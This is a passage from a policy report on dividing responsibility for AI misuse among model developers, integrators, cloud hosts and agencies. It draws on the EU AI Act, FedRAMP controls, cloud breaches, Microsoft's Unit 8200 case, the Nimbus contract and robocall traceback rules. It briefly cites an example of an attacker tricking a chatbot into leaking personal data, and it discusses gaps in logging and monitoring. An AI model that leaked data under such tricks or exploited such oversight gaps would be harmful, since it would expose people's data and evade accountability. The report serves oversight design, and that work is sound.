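The integrator has more duties, because the Act classes tools for assessing evidence as "high-risk". It must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when it designs the system, make sure the system can keep logs, build in human oversight and monitor performance after sale. Under Article 25, it must also agree in writing with suppliers of important components on the information, technical access and help it will need. This addresses a weakness in the GSA clause, under which an integrator may be responsible for a model but unable to get what it needs from the developer.

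Under Article 26, the police force must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under the force's control for at least six months. If the force has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and a regulator. The duty to inform does not cover law-enforcement bodies' sensitive operational data. This exception protects live investigations, but it could leave the integrator knowing little about what went wrong.

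### When an integrator or agency takes over as provider

A company that builds a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start. Under Article 25, a company or agency becomes a provider later if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

A police force could therefore become a provider without intending to. If it bought a general chatbot to draft letters and then reconfigured it to assess witnesses' statements, it would take on the provider's duties for that system. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A restriction in a supplier's terms can thus have legal effect under the AI Act even if the supplier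 can't see whether customers obey it.

An integrator can also become the provider of a modified model, but this is harder. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a system prompt or connecting a database would fall far below that threshold.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

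The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The dates in the table are for high-risk uses that the Act lists by sector, such as policing, migration and access to public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Start |
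|---|---|---|
| Article 5: bans on practices such as social scoring | Suppliers and users | February 2025 |
| Article 53: documentation and information for integrators | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Article 55: systemic risks | Providers of the most capable models | August 2025 |
| Article 25: changes of role and cooperation along the chain | Integrators, agencies and their suppliers | December 2027 |
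| Article 26: oversight, monitoring and logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 |

Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, the developer has more duties under the Act than the integrator or the agency, although it is usually furthest from where the model is used.

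The bans in Article 5 are the main exception. They apply to whoever supplies or uses a system for a forbidden practice, so an agency that scored citizens on their social behaviour and treated them unfairly as a result could not shift responsibility to its integrator. But each member state decides how far regulators may fine public authorities, so an integrator could face a large fine for its part in a forbidden practice while the agency is not fined at all.

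### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the Act would apply if an intelligence service passed its system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations. An integrator that sold the same platform to an army and a police force would have to comply with the Act for the police version, but could omit the required oversight and logs from the army's version.

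The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. Anthropic would therefore keep its duties under Articles 53 and 55 for a version of Claude on general sale in Europe, even if an army also used it. Anthropic would still have to give the army's integrator its acceptable-use policy, but the Act would not require the integrator to pass the policy on or the army to follow it.

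## How does cloud computing divide responsibility, and where does the division fail?

Cloud companies split security work with their customers, including military ones, under the shared-responsibility model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the provider security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and the customer security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it runs there. AWS protects its buildings, maintains the machines and runs the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer decides who may log in, what data they may open and whether to encrypt it. AWS has failed if a thief walks out of a data centre with a disk, but if an agency leaves a file of tax records open to the internet, the agency has failed, even though the file is on Amazon's equipment.

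How responsibility is divided depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual server from AWS has to update the operating system and set up the firewall itself. With Amazon's file-storage service, AWS looks after the operating system, and the customer only has to classify its data and set permissions. Customers using finished software, such as web email, have even less to do. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* uses a similar scale, at one end of which the customer runs its own data centre and is responsible for everything.

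Some duties, such as patching and training, fall on both AWS and the customer, but they are separate duties because neither side can do the other's share. AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own applications, and each trains its own staff.

The shared responsibility model divides duties between a provider and a customer, but Palantir is both AWS's customer and the agency's provider. A rule that "the customer" must control log-ins therefore leaves unclear whether Palantir or the agency has to do it.

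### The government's table of controls

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, turned this model into detailed paperwork. It divides security into "controls", which are single requirements such as locking an account after repeated failed log-ins. In a template for security plans, FedRAMP (2023) had each provider tick a box for each control to show who was responsible.

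| Origin of the control | Who does the work | FedRAMP's example |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | The provider, through company-wide measures, measures for one system, or both | Scanning the corporate network and the system's databases |
| Configured by customer | The agency, by changing a setting | User profiles and audit settings |
| Provided by customer | The agency, by adding its own hardware or software | A sign-on system for two-factor log-ins |
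| Shared | The provider and the agency each do part | Security-awareness training |
| Inherited | Another cloud provider that FedRAMP has already authorised | Physical security at the data centre |

An independent assessor tests the provider's part of a shared control. The agency documents and tests its own part, and the provider is not required to have that part tested.

The template also lets a provider inherit a control only from a service that FedRAMP has authorised. If its supplier has no authorisation, the provider is fully responsible for the control, even when the supplier does the work. An integrator that built a model service without FedRAMP authorisation into its platform therefore could not blame the developer for missing logs.

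FedRAMP is now replacing this paperwork. It published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and they become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, with later deadlines for some rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. FedRAMP has archived the old templates for summarising controls and customers' duties, according to Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Schellman's *The New FedRAMP Era is Here* (2026) explains that providers under the older certification process must still account for every control, but in a new document, the Security Decision Record.

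FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) also requires providers to explain how to run the most powerful administrator accounts securely. Agencies must review that guidance, configure the relevant settings and decide for themselves whether to authorise the system (FedRAMP, 2026). An agency cannot normally demand more material from a certified provider than FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. An agency that wanted extra evidence about how a platform catches misuse might therefore have to justify the request.

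### Audit logging along the chain

Audit logging shows how such a table would work for a frontier model. One control in the 2023 template requires the system to generate records of chosen events. Another requires the provider to keep those records online for at least 90 days, then offline for the period set by federal archive rules. Both controls apply at every FedRAMP level.

Suppose an analyst at a civilian agency uses a model on an integrator's AWS-hosted platform to compile a list of people who have criticised the agency. The duties might divide as follows, though the details would depend on the contracts and the platform's design.

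| Party | What it could record | Likely place in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing, if it only supplied the model; requests and answers, if it runs the service | None, or a provider with its own authorisation |
| Cloud host | The integrator's account called the model at 10.40 | Provider, with the integrator inheriting the control |
| Integrator | Which analyst asked, which records the platform fetched and which tools ran | Provider, or shared with the agency |
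| Agency | Which project the analyst was working on and who approved it | Customer |

All four could meet their obligations without anyone noticing the list. FedRAMP draws on a security catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which requires audit records to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who was involved. The catalogue does not specifically require the text of a prompt, so the integrator's records could meet the requirement without showing what the analyst used the model for.

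The government's controls do address misuse by individuals. Before logging in, users must see a notice that the system may monitor them and that unauthorised use can bring criminal and civil penalties. Other controls cover insider threats, rules of behaviour and sanctions for staff. An analyst who compiled the list for private revenge would probably break several of these rules. The controls would do little if the head of the agency had ordered the list, because the analyst's access would then be authorised.

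### Versions for AI

Several organisations have adapted the shared responsibility model to AI since 2023. Microsoft's version, the simplest, divides an AI system into three layers. Whoever runs the platform layer, which contains the AI model, has to filter harmful requests and answers. At the application layer, somebody has to inspect what the software adds to a prompt and what it exchanges with other tools. The usage layer covers what people do with the product, and Microsoft advises customers to update their acceptable-use policies and educate their staff.

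Microsoft's filter might catch a request for help with a bomb but would probably miss the list of critics. The usage layer relies on the customer to write and follow its own rules.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, deals better with long supply chains. In *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), it says it wants to end arguments in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) therefore breaks the system into components and makes exactly one party accountable for each.

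Under CoSAI's division of responsibility, an integrator and an agency would each know what to fix after a failure. In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping the damage within one customer's system. The application developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could access.

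CoSAI is less helpful when the organisation itself is misusing the model. It makes the customer organisation accountable for the usage policy and lists the model provider as "Not Involved". That makes sense for an employer's rules for its own staff, but it does not provide for a policy like Anthropic's, which also restricts the employer. CoSAI also makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, so Anthropic would answer for the filter without having a say in the policy that the filter is supposed to apply.

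When staff use outside AI services, CoSAI again makes their organisation accountable for monitoring and enforcement and gives the AI provider a supporting role. It sets no consequences for a party that fails, leaving those to contracts and regulation. CoSAI also makes an exception to its principle of one accountable party for highly autonomous AI agents, where the agent's provider and the application developer share accountability.

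The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit standards body, comes closest to covering misuse by an authorised customer. Its AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives and comes with 320 assessment questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles: the model provider, the cloud provider, the company that connects models into a platform, the company that builds the application, and the customer. Palantir could plausibly hold two of these roles. The General Services Administration included similar role definitions in a draft contract clause this summer, then dropped them.

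One of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls requires organisations to enforce acceptable-use rules for the AI services they offer, so it applies to a supplier's customers as well as its staff. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells all parties to specify prohibited uses, such as surveillance, and to back the rules with logging, suspension and a way to escalate violations. Model providers should also build enforcement into the model's inputs, outputs or access controls, review interactions that may break the policy, and share information that helps other companies flag misuse.

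If Anthropic followed this guidance, it would have to review suspicious government requests, which it could not do at the Pentagon. The guidance also calls for every party to have a policy, but this control does not settle whose policy prevails if Anthropic forbids something the agency allows. The matrix is not law, so an agency can leave it out of its contracts.

### Snowflake and the safeguards customers left off

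Security breaches show how well the ordinary division of responsibility works when provider and customer want to prevent the same thing. In 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated and published its findings that June in *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*. By then, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected.

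The thieves logged in with Snowflake customers' passwords and did not break into Snowflake's own systems. Malware had copied the passwords from infected computers, in some cases as early as 2020, and some customers had not changed them for years. The affected accounts did not restrict log-ins to trusted networks or use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. AT&T, one of the victims, said the thieves took records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers, mostly covering six months of 2022.

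Under the shared-responsibility model, these were the customers' failures, because Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication and they had not used it. But Snowflake had made an important safeguard optional, and one provider could change the default far more easily than thousands of customers could remember the setting. In July 2024, Snowflake let administrators require multi-factor authentication for all their users. That October, multi-factor authentication became the default for people using new accounts, and Snowflake later announced that it would phase out password-only log-ins.

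FedRAMP has been more cautious about requiring secure defaults. Its 2026 rules say only that providers "should" set them, and the recommendation covers only administrators and other privileged accounts. FedRAMP does require multi-factor authentication for ordinary users, but its 2023 template lets a provider rely on the agency to supply it.

Integrators could apply the lesson to AI by turning on prompt logs and confirmation steps by default. That would help an agency that had forgotten them, but an agency that intends a prohibited use has a reason to turn them off again. Snowflake's customers, by contrast, had every reason to keep thieves out once they understood the danger.

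### Microsoft and the logs that cost extra

Microsoft, the cloud provider, was at fault in the 2023 breach of US government email, but a customer discovered the breach. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, described it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that open email accounts. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

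The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on 15 June 2023. It had a more expensive Microsoft licence, which included a log of each time somebody opened a message, and its security staff had written an alert to spot unusual entries. The department reported the intrusion to Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft began investigating. Agencies with cheaper licences did not have that log, so they could not have caught the hackers in the same way.

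The customer was therefore responsible for watching its own accounts, but Microsoft controlled the evidence and charged extra for it. FedRAMP's logging control allowed this because it covers event types that "the system is capable of auditing", so a provider could meet it with a system that recorded less than an investigator would need.

The Board concluded that the breach was preventable, criticised Microsoft's security culture, and recommended that cloud providers supply essential logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already promised in July 2023, under government pressure, to give more customers free access to such logs. By February 2024, it had made them available to all federal agencies that used its auditing product, whatever their licence, and doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

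An integrator that sells prompt logs as an optional extra could create the same problem for an agency's inspector general. A table of duties should also list who supplies the evidence for each duty and who pays for it. But even free logs went to the customer, which was appropriate only because the customer was not the intruder.

### An Israeli military unit on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft told the Guardian that it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored on Azure.

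In May 2025, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. This was a respectable answer by the standards of cloud security, under which a provider is supposed to keep customers' data safe without reading it.

The August report led Microsoft to open another review. The company looked at its own business records, such as financial documents and staff emails, but did not open the Israeli defence ministry's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including on the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, and that it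 did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

The case is partly encouraging for those who want cloud hosts to enforce usage policies. Microsoft could learn enough to act without examining the recordings, because a host knows what a customer buys, how much it stores and where. It also withdrew only particular services from one unit instead of cutting off the customer entirely, and Smith said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

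However, Microsoft acted only after reporters told it what to look for. Microsoft might see from its records that a military unit was storing an unusual amount of data, but an army can have lawful reasons for a large archive. The reporters had sources who knew what the recordings were. The Guardian also reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit quickly moved the data out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer it to AWS, so a ban by one host may only send the customer to another.

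### The Nimbus contract

A host's power to suspend a customer also depends on its contract with that customer. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025, the same three outlets reported, based on leaked Israeli finance-ministry documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if its use violates their terms of service. The companies could reportedly face financial penalties and legal action for doing so.

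The outlets also described a secret signal. If a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbade the company to disclose the order, the company would send Israel a payment whose amount identified the court's country.

Both companies denied wrongdoing. Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or elsewhere. Amazon said it had a rigorous process for handling lawful orders for customer data and no process for getting round its duty to keep them confidential. These replies mainly concerned the alleged signal, so they do little to clarify whether either company could suspend service. Google had previously said that Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud must follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

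Google's earlier statement and the reported contract could both be accurate if the ministries had to follow the policy but Google had no right to cut them off for breaking it. Google could then complain, negotiate or perhaps refuse to renew, but the prohibited use could continue in the meantime. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus. According to the Guardian's sources, its bid suffered because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. That may help explain why Microsoft could withdraw services in 2025, though those services were under a different agreement.

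American national-security agencies are moving towards similar terms under President Trump's June memorandum. A table that made the cloud host responsible for suspension would be of little use if the agency's contract prohibited suspension.

### Can the table work for misuse?

The most useful practice to borrow from cloud security is writing duties down one by one. Under a general promise to "prevent misuse", Anthropic, AWS, Palantir and an agency could each assume that somebody else was reading the logs. With a table of duties, they would have to name the company that generates the log, the person who reviews it and the official who receives a report. Under FedRAMP's inheritance rule, the provider selling to the agency keeps a duty by default unless somebody further up the chain has accepted it in a form the government recognises. For a model inside Palantir's platform, that provider would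 usually be Palantir.

The customer's share of cloud security duties is harder to apply to prohibited uses. Providers can leave many security duties to customers because customers suffer if they neglect them. AT&T had to explain the theft to its own subscribers, and the State Department lost its own emails. But a rule against misuse restricts the customer to protect other people. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no contract with Microsoft and no access to its logs, and the unit had no interest in reporting itself.

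FedRAMP's testing arrangements would therefore need to change. An agency can reasonably test its own two-factor log-ins, because it wants them to work. But if it also tested whether its leaders were using a model for forbidden surveillance, the officials responsible for the surveillance could choose the tester, set the questions and keep the results. A tester whom those officials could not appoint or dismiss would need to check whether the agency was meeting its duties.

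## Should a model supplier have to carry every lawful use, as a telephone company does?

A telephone company connects a call without asking what it is for. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term would put AI suppliers in a similar position by setting aside the developer's usage policy. But in return for serving everyone, telephone companies are rarely held liable for what their customers say on the line.

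### The duty to serve and the protection from blame

A common carrier is a business that carries goods, passengers or messages for the public at large. US law applied the idea to railways before telephones. Section 201 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires carriers to provide service "upon reasonable request", and Section 202 bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in their charges and services. A telephone company therefore can't refuse to connect a political party, or charge it double, just because the company's managers dislike the party's programme.

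In National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC (1976), the D.C. Circuit held that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whom to serve and on what terms. A common carrier's customers must also be able to send messages of their own choosing. Anthropic probably would not count as a common carrier under this test, because it negotiated separate exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies.

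Telephone companies' protection from liability comes partly from court rulings. In Anderson v. New York Telephone Co. (1974), a customer had rented equipment that played defamatory recordings to anyone who called. New York's highest court held that the telephone company was not liable to the man the recordings attacked, because it had not published them.

A carrier's duty to serve everyone and its protection from liability for what customers say depend on each other. A company that must connect everyone can't turn away the customers most likely to break the law, so holding it liable for their words would punish it for obeying that duty. Liability would also give it a good reason to listen in and disconnect anyone who sounded risky, and customers would lose both their privacy and their right to service. In a 2021 opinion about social-media platforms, Justice Clarence Thomas noted that governments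 have sometimes restricted carriers' freedom to reject customers and given them immunity from certain lawsuits in exchange.

### Does "any lawful use" come with the protection?

The Pentagon's term creates a contractual duty to serve that differs from a carrier's. A carrier must serve the whole public on similar terms, whereas a developer that accepts the Pentagon's term can still refuse a bank or a foreign army. The Pentagon may also get more than a telephone customer does, since a telephone company has to connect a call but isn't expected to help the caller decide what to say. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the department's unclassified systems.

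A developer that simply accepts "any lawful use" gives up its right to refuse but keeps whatever liability it already had, because the term doesn't include a telephone company's protection from blame. A contract between the Pentagon and OpenAI cannot stop an injured third party from suing OpenAI. The Pentagon could promise to cover the company's losses, but federal law generally prevents agencies from making such promises open-ended without special authority. Immunity would have to come from Congress or the courts, which have also protected online hosts in some circumstances.

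Telephone customers and carriers can also take service disputes to a court or to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers. Under the Pentagon's term, the agency that wants to use the model is usually the first to decide whether the use is lawful.

### What carriers must do, and when

Carriers have always had duties. Most begin with a notice, an order or a request from outside the company, so a carrier can comply without monitoring calls for wrongdoing.

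Under a federal gambling statute, 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), for example, a carrier must end a customer's service if a law-enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the customer is using the line to send or receive illegal gambling information. The carrier must first give the customer reasonable notice. It owes no damages for complying, and the customer can ask a court to restore the line. The carrier has to act on the agency's notice but doesn't have to look for illegal gambling itself, which is left to the police.

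To make wiretaps possible, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to the government when a court order or other legal authority requires it. But a carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The Act exempts information services, so it probably does not cover an AI platform. Its limit on decryption would still be a sensible model for an integrator when only its government customer holds the keys to the prompt logs.

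The table also includes the FCC's rules on robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recording.

| Duty | Trigger | What the carrier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Written notice from law enforcement | End service to the customer |
| Wiretaps | Court order or other legal authority | Deliver the target's communications |
| Caller identification | A call entering an internet-based telephone network | Sign the call and grade what it knows about the caller |
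| Knowing the customer | A new or renewing customer | Take effective measures against illegal calls |
| Knowing the upstream provider | Accepting calls directly from another company | Check that it is not sending a high volume of illegal calls |
| Traceback | Request from the FCC, law enforcement or the industry's tracing group | Name the company that handed over the call, within 24 hours |
| Blocking | FCC notice of suspected illegal calls | Investigate, then block the calls or name their source |
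| Cutting off a provider | Final FCC order against that provider | Block everything it sends directly, within 30 days |

### How the robocall chain works

Robocalls are the closest parallel to misuse along an AI supply chain. A call may pass through several companies, and the one that connects it to the victim often knows nothing about the caller.

Suppose a fraudster makes 100,000 calls that appear to come from a bank. The fraudster's telephone company, the originating provider, passes the calls to an intermediate provider. That company passes them to the terminating provider, which serves the people who answer.

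The originating provider must attach a digitally signed record to each call under standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that the record contains the provider's name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. An A means the provider knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The terminating provider checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. None of these companies has to know what the caller says. The system works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can arrive without its record.

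Telephone companies also have to check whom they deal with. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the originating provider to know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop them from making illegal calls. Every provider must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the company directly upstream is not sending it a high volume of illegal calls. The terminating provider therefore has to investigate the intermediate provider that hands it calls, but not the fraudster who made them.

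A telephone company must also refuse calls from any provider missing from the Robocall Mitigation Database. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), this public register holds more than 11,000 filings in which providers describe their precautions against robocalls. The law firm Kelley Drye reports that providers must now recertify their filings by 1 March each year.

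If the calls get through anyway, investigators can trace them. The FCC, law enforcement or a registered industry group, which must be a neutral third party, sends a traceback request to the terminating provider. The provider must name the company that handed it the call, as the telecoms consultancy JSI explains. The investigators then ask that company the same question, and so on back to the caller. Each company has 24 hours to answer, not counting weekends and federal holidays. In the Federal Register (2023), the FCC justified the deadline partly by noting that companies keep call records for different lengths of time, so a slow answer from one company could give another time to dispose of the evidence.

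Blocking takes longer, since the FCC first sends a notice describing the suspected calls and allows at least 14 days for a response. A provider that originated the calls, or brought them in from abroad, must block them and any substantially similar ones. A provider that only passed them along mainly has to identify the company that sent them. If a provider does not comply, the FCC issues an initial order, allows at least 14 more days for a response, and can then issue a final order. Every company that takes calls directly from that provider must then block all of that provider's traffic.

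The rules protect companies that accidentally block lawful calls while following a notice. They also forbid using these powers to block 911 calls. A military customer would want a similar exception before it let anyone cut off an AI platform.

### Lingo and the fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them, according to Baker Botts. Lingo Telecom received the calls from its upstream provider, Life Corporation, and gave them an A, the highest level of caller ID attestation, without independently checking whether Life Corporation's customers were entitled to use the number.

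That grade made other companies less likely to notice the deception, according to FCC statements quoted in RCR Wireless' *FCC settles with voice provider over political deepfake robocalls*. In May 2024, the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million. In August, Lingo settled for $1 million and a compliance plan, the law firm Mintz (2024) reported. In an announcement published by Telecompetitor (2024), the FCC called the plan the first of its kind. The plan requires Lingo to follow the caller-identification rules strictly and check more thoroughly what its customers and upstream providers tell it.

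The FCC penalised Lingo for vouching for a number it had not checked, not for failing to listen to the recording. It brought a separate case against Kramer for the spoofed calls. An integrator could have a similar duty to check what it vouches for. If Palantir told Anthropic that a request came from an authorised disease-control project without checking that the project existed, Palantir could be held responsible for the false assurance, and the agency for what it did with the model.

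### The rules in 2026

Despite these rules, Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls each month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. The FCC cites an analysis by ZipDX, a conferencing company, that found 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls examined. It also cites evidence that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten most prolific originators of robocalls carried an A grade. Telephone companies earn more by carrying more calls, so a company that grades its own customers has a reason to grade them generously.

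In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring companies to collect and verify information about their upstream providers, review those providers' compliance, monitor their calls and act on warning signs. The requirements would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC publishes a final version, so companies can still largely choose their own methods. The FCC is also considering a public measure of how well providers tackle illegal calls, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*.

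Another proposal would make providers identify their customers more carefully. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* notes that the FCC has asked whether companies further down the chain could be liable when an originating provider fails to do this. Mintz (2026) describes the customer and upstream proposals together as an attempt to "deputize" providers.

Under final rules the FCC adopted in November, internet-telephone companies need new national-security certifications before they can obtain US numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, reported that the agency also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers. Being a carrier now involves a good deal of vetting,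 though carriers still don't have to judge what callers say.

### The case for treating AI suppliers as carriers

Supporters of carrier-style rules usually start from market concentration. When one company owns the only telephone line into a town, it can silence a customer by refusing service. In his 2021 opinion, Thomas saw a fair argument for regulating some digital platforms like carriers, partly because a few private companies controlled so much speech. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman applied similar reasoning to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that parts of the industry are highly concentrated and that traditional tools of utility regulation, including rules against discrimination, could help govern it.

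This argument is stronger for cloud computing than for the Pentagon's choice of model. The department had several other suppliers available when it dropped Claude, although switching took time.

That delay supports an argument about dependence, since an army in the middle of an operation can't wait for a new supplier. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. A guaranteed notice period would deal with most of this problem by requiring the supplier to keep providing the existing service for, say, six months, without requiring it to accept uses it had always refused.

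The Pentagon's main argument has been about who should make public decisions. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as writing that the Pentagon "will not let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. The reported post does not mention common carriage, but the reasoning is similar. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive. If every developer banned a lawful form of intelligence work, a handful of companies would in effect have overridden the law that allows it.

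Probably the best argument for carrier status is that elected representatives should decide how the military uses AI, but it supports less than the Pentagon asked for. Telephone companies must serve all comers under a statute that Congress passed and an independent commission applies. The Pentagon wrote its lawful-use term itself and put it in its own contracts. Someone who accepts the argument could just as easily conclude that Congress should set the limits.

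### The case against

The main objection is that a model composes its answers rather than carrying someone else's words. When an analyst asks Claude which sites to strike, Claude's training affects the answer. A telephone call conveys the same words on any network, but Claude and Grok, or two versions of Claude, may answer the same question differently. This variation would make a ban on discrimination hard to apply. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether Anthropic treated two agencies equally if it gave one a version that refused less often.

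A developer also has a weaker claim than a carrier to protection from blame, because it influences its model's answers. New York Telephone could reasonably disown a recording that its customer had made, but OpenAI would find it harder to disown a target list that its own model had written.

Existing law also suggests that a model supplier is not a common carrier. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit held in *In re MCP No. 185* that even broadband companies are not common carriers, and set aside the FCC's latest attempt to regulate them as such. Under the Communications Act, telecommunications means transmitting the user's chosen information "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers a capability for "generating", "transforming" or "processing" information, among other things, and its provider is not a common carrier for that service. The court decided that internet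 access is an information service because it lets customers acquire, store and use data.

The court denied a rehearing in March 2025, and in August public-interest groups decided not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Law360. A language model fits the definition of an information service more easily than broadband does, because generating text is its main function. The FCC therefore almost certainly could not make Anthropic a common carrier under the current Act. Congress could pass a new law, but that law might face a constitutional challenge.

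A model supplier challenging a law that required it to carry every lawful use would probably rely on freedom of speech. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, suggests that Anthropic could have relied on 303 Creative v. Elenis, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites with messages she opposed. By analogy, a law that forced Anthropic to train Claude to write things the company objects to might compel Anthropic to speak.

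It is uncertain whether courts would accept this argument. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Few people would think a ranking of enemy radar sites inside Palantir's software expresses Anthropic's opinions. The argument seems stronger for training, in which Anthropic's staff decide what character and values Claude should have.

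A contributor to Lawfare argues more simply, from freedom of contract, that a company may decide which uses it sells its product for, and a government that dislikes the limits can buy something else. This argument is persuasive while there are several suppliers, but it would be much less so if one company made every capable model or if all developers adopted the same ban.

### What an integrator could borrow

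Integrators could copy the robocall system's method, which lets investigators trace a call from company to company without hearing it, and they would not have to become carriers to do so. Palantir's platform could attach a signed record to each request, identifying the agency, the project and the category of use the agency had authorised, but leaving out the prompt and the documents. The cloud host and the developer could then check that Palantir had vouched for the request, even if their staff could not read it.

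If a classifier flagged a series of requests about warheads from a project registered as disease research, a neutral body with the necessary security clearances could ask the host which account had sent them, then ask Palantir which project and official were responsible. An Anthropic executive would no longer have to call Palantir and risk seeming to try to veto an operation. Palantir would have to keep its records for a fixed period and answer by a deadline, as telephone companies must answer traceback requests.

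The agency would have to agree to this in its contract, because a record of which project used a model, and for what kind of work, could count as protected information about government use under the GSA clause. Palantir would also face the conflict of interest that inflates robocall grades, because it would be vouching for the projects of the agency that pays it. Cutting off an offender, the last step in the robocall chain, would conflict with the president's June memorandum against supplier shut-offs.

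Tracing a request also depends on someone asking for the trace. The victim of a robocall knows about the call and can complain, but a person whose name a model has added to an agency's list of critics may never find out.

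## When does a supplier become liable for a customer's misuse?

AI suppliers aren't protected from blame as telephone companies are, but they are still seldom liable for what customers do with their products. A hardware shop, for example, doesn't have to pay for a burglary just because it sold the crowbar. To win damages from a supplier, a victim must usually show that the customer broke the law and that the supplier was to blame for its part in it.

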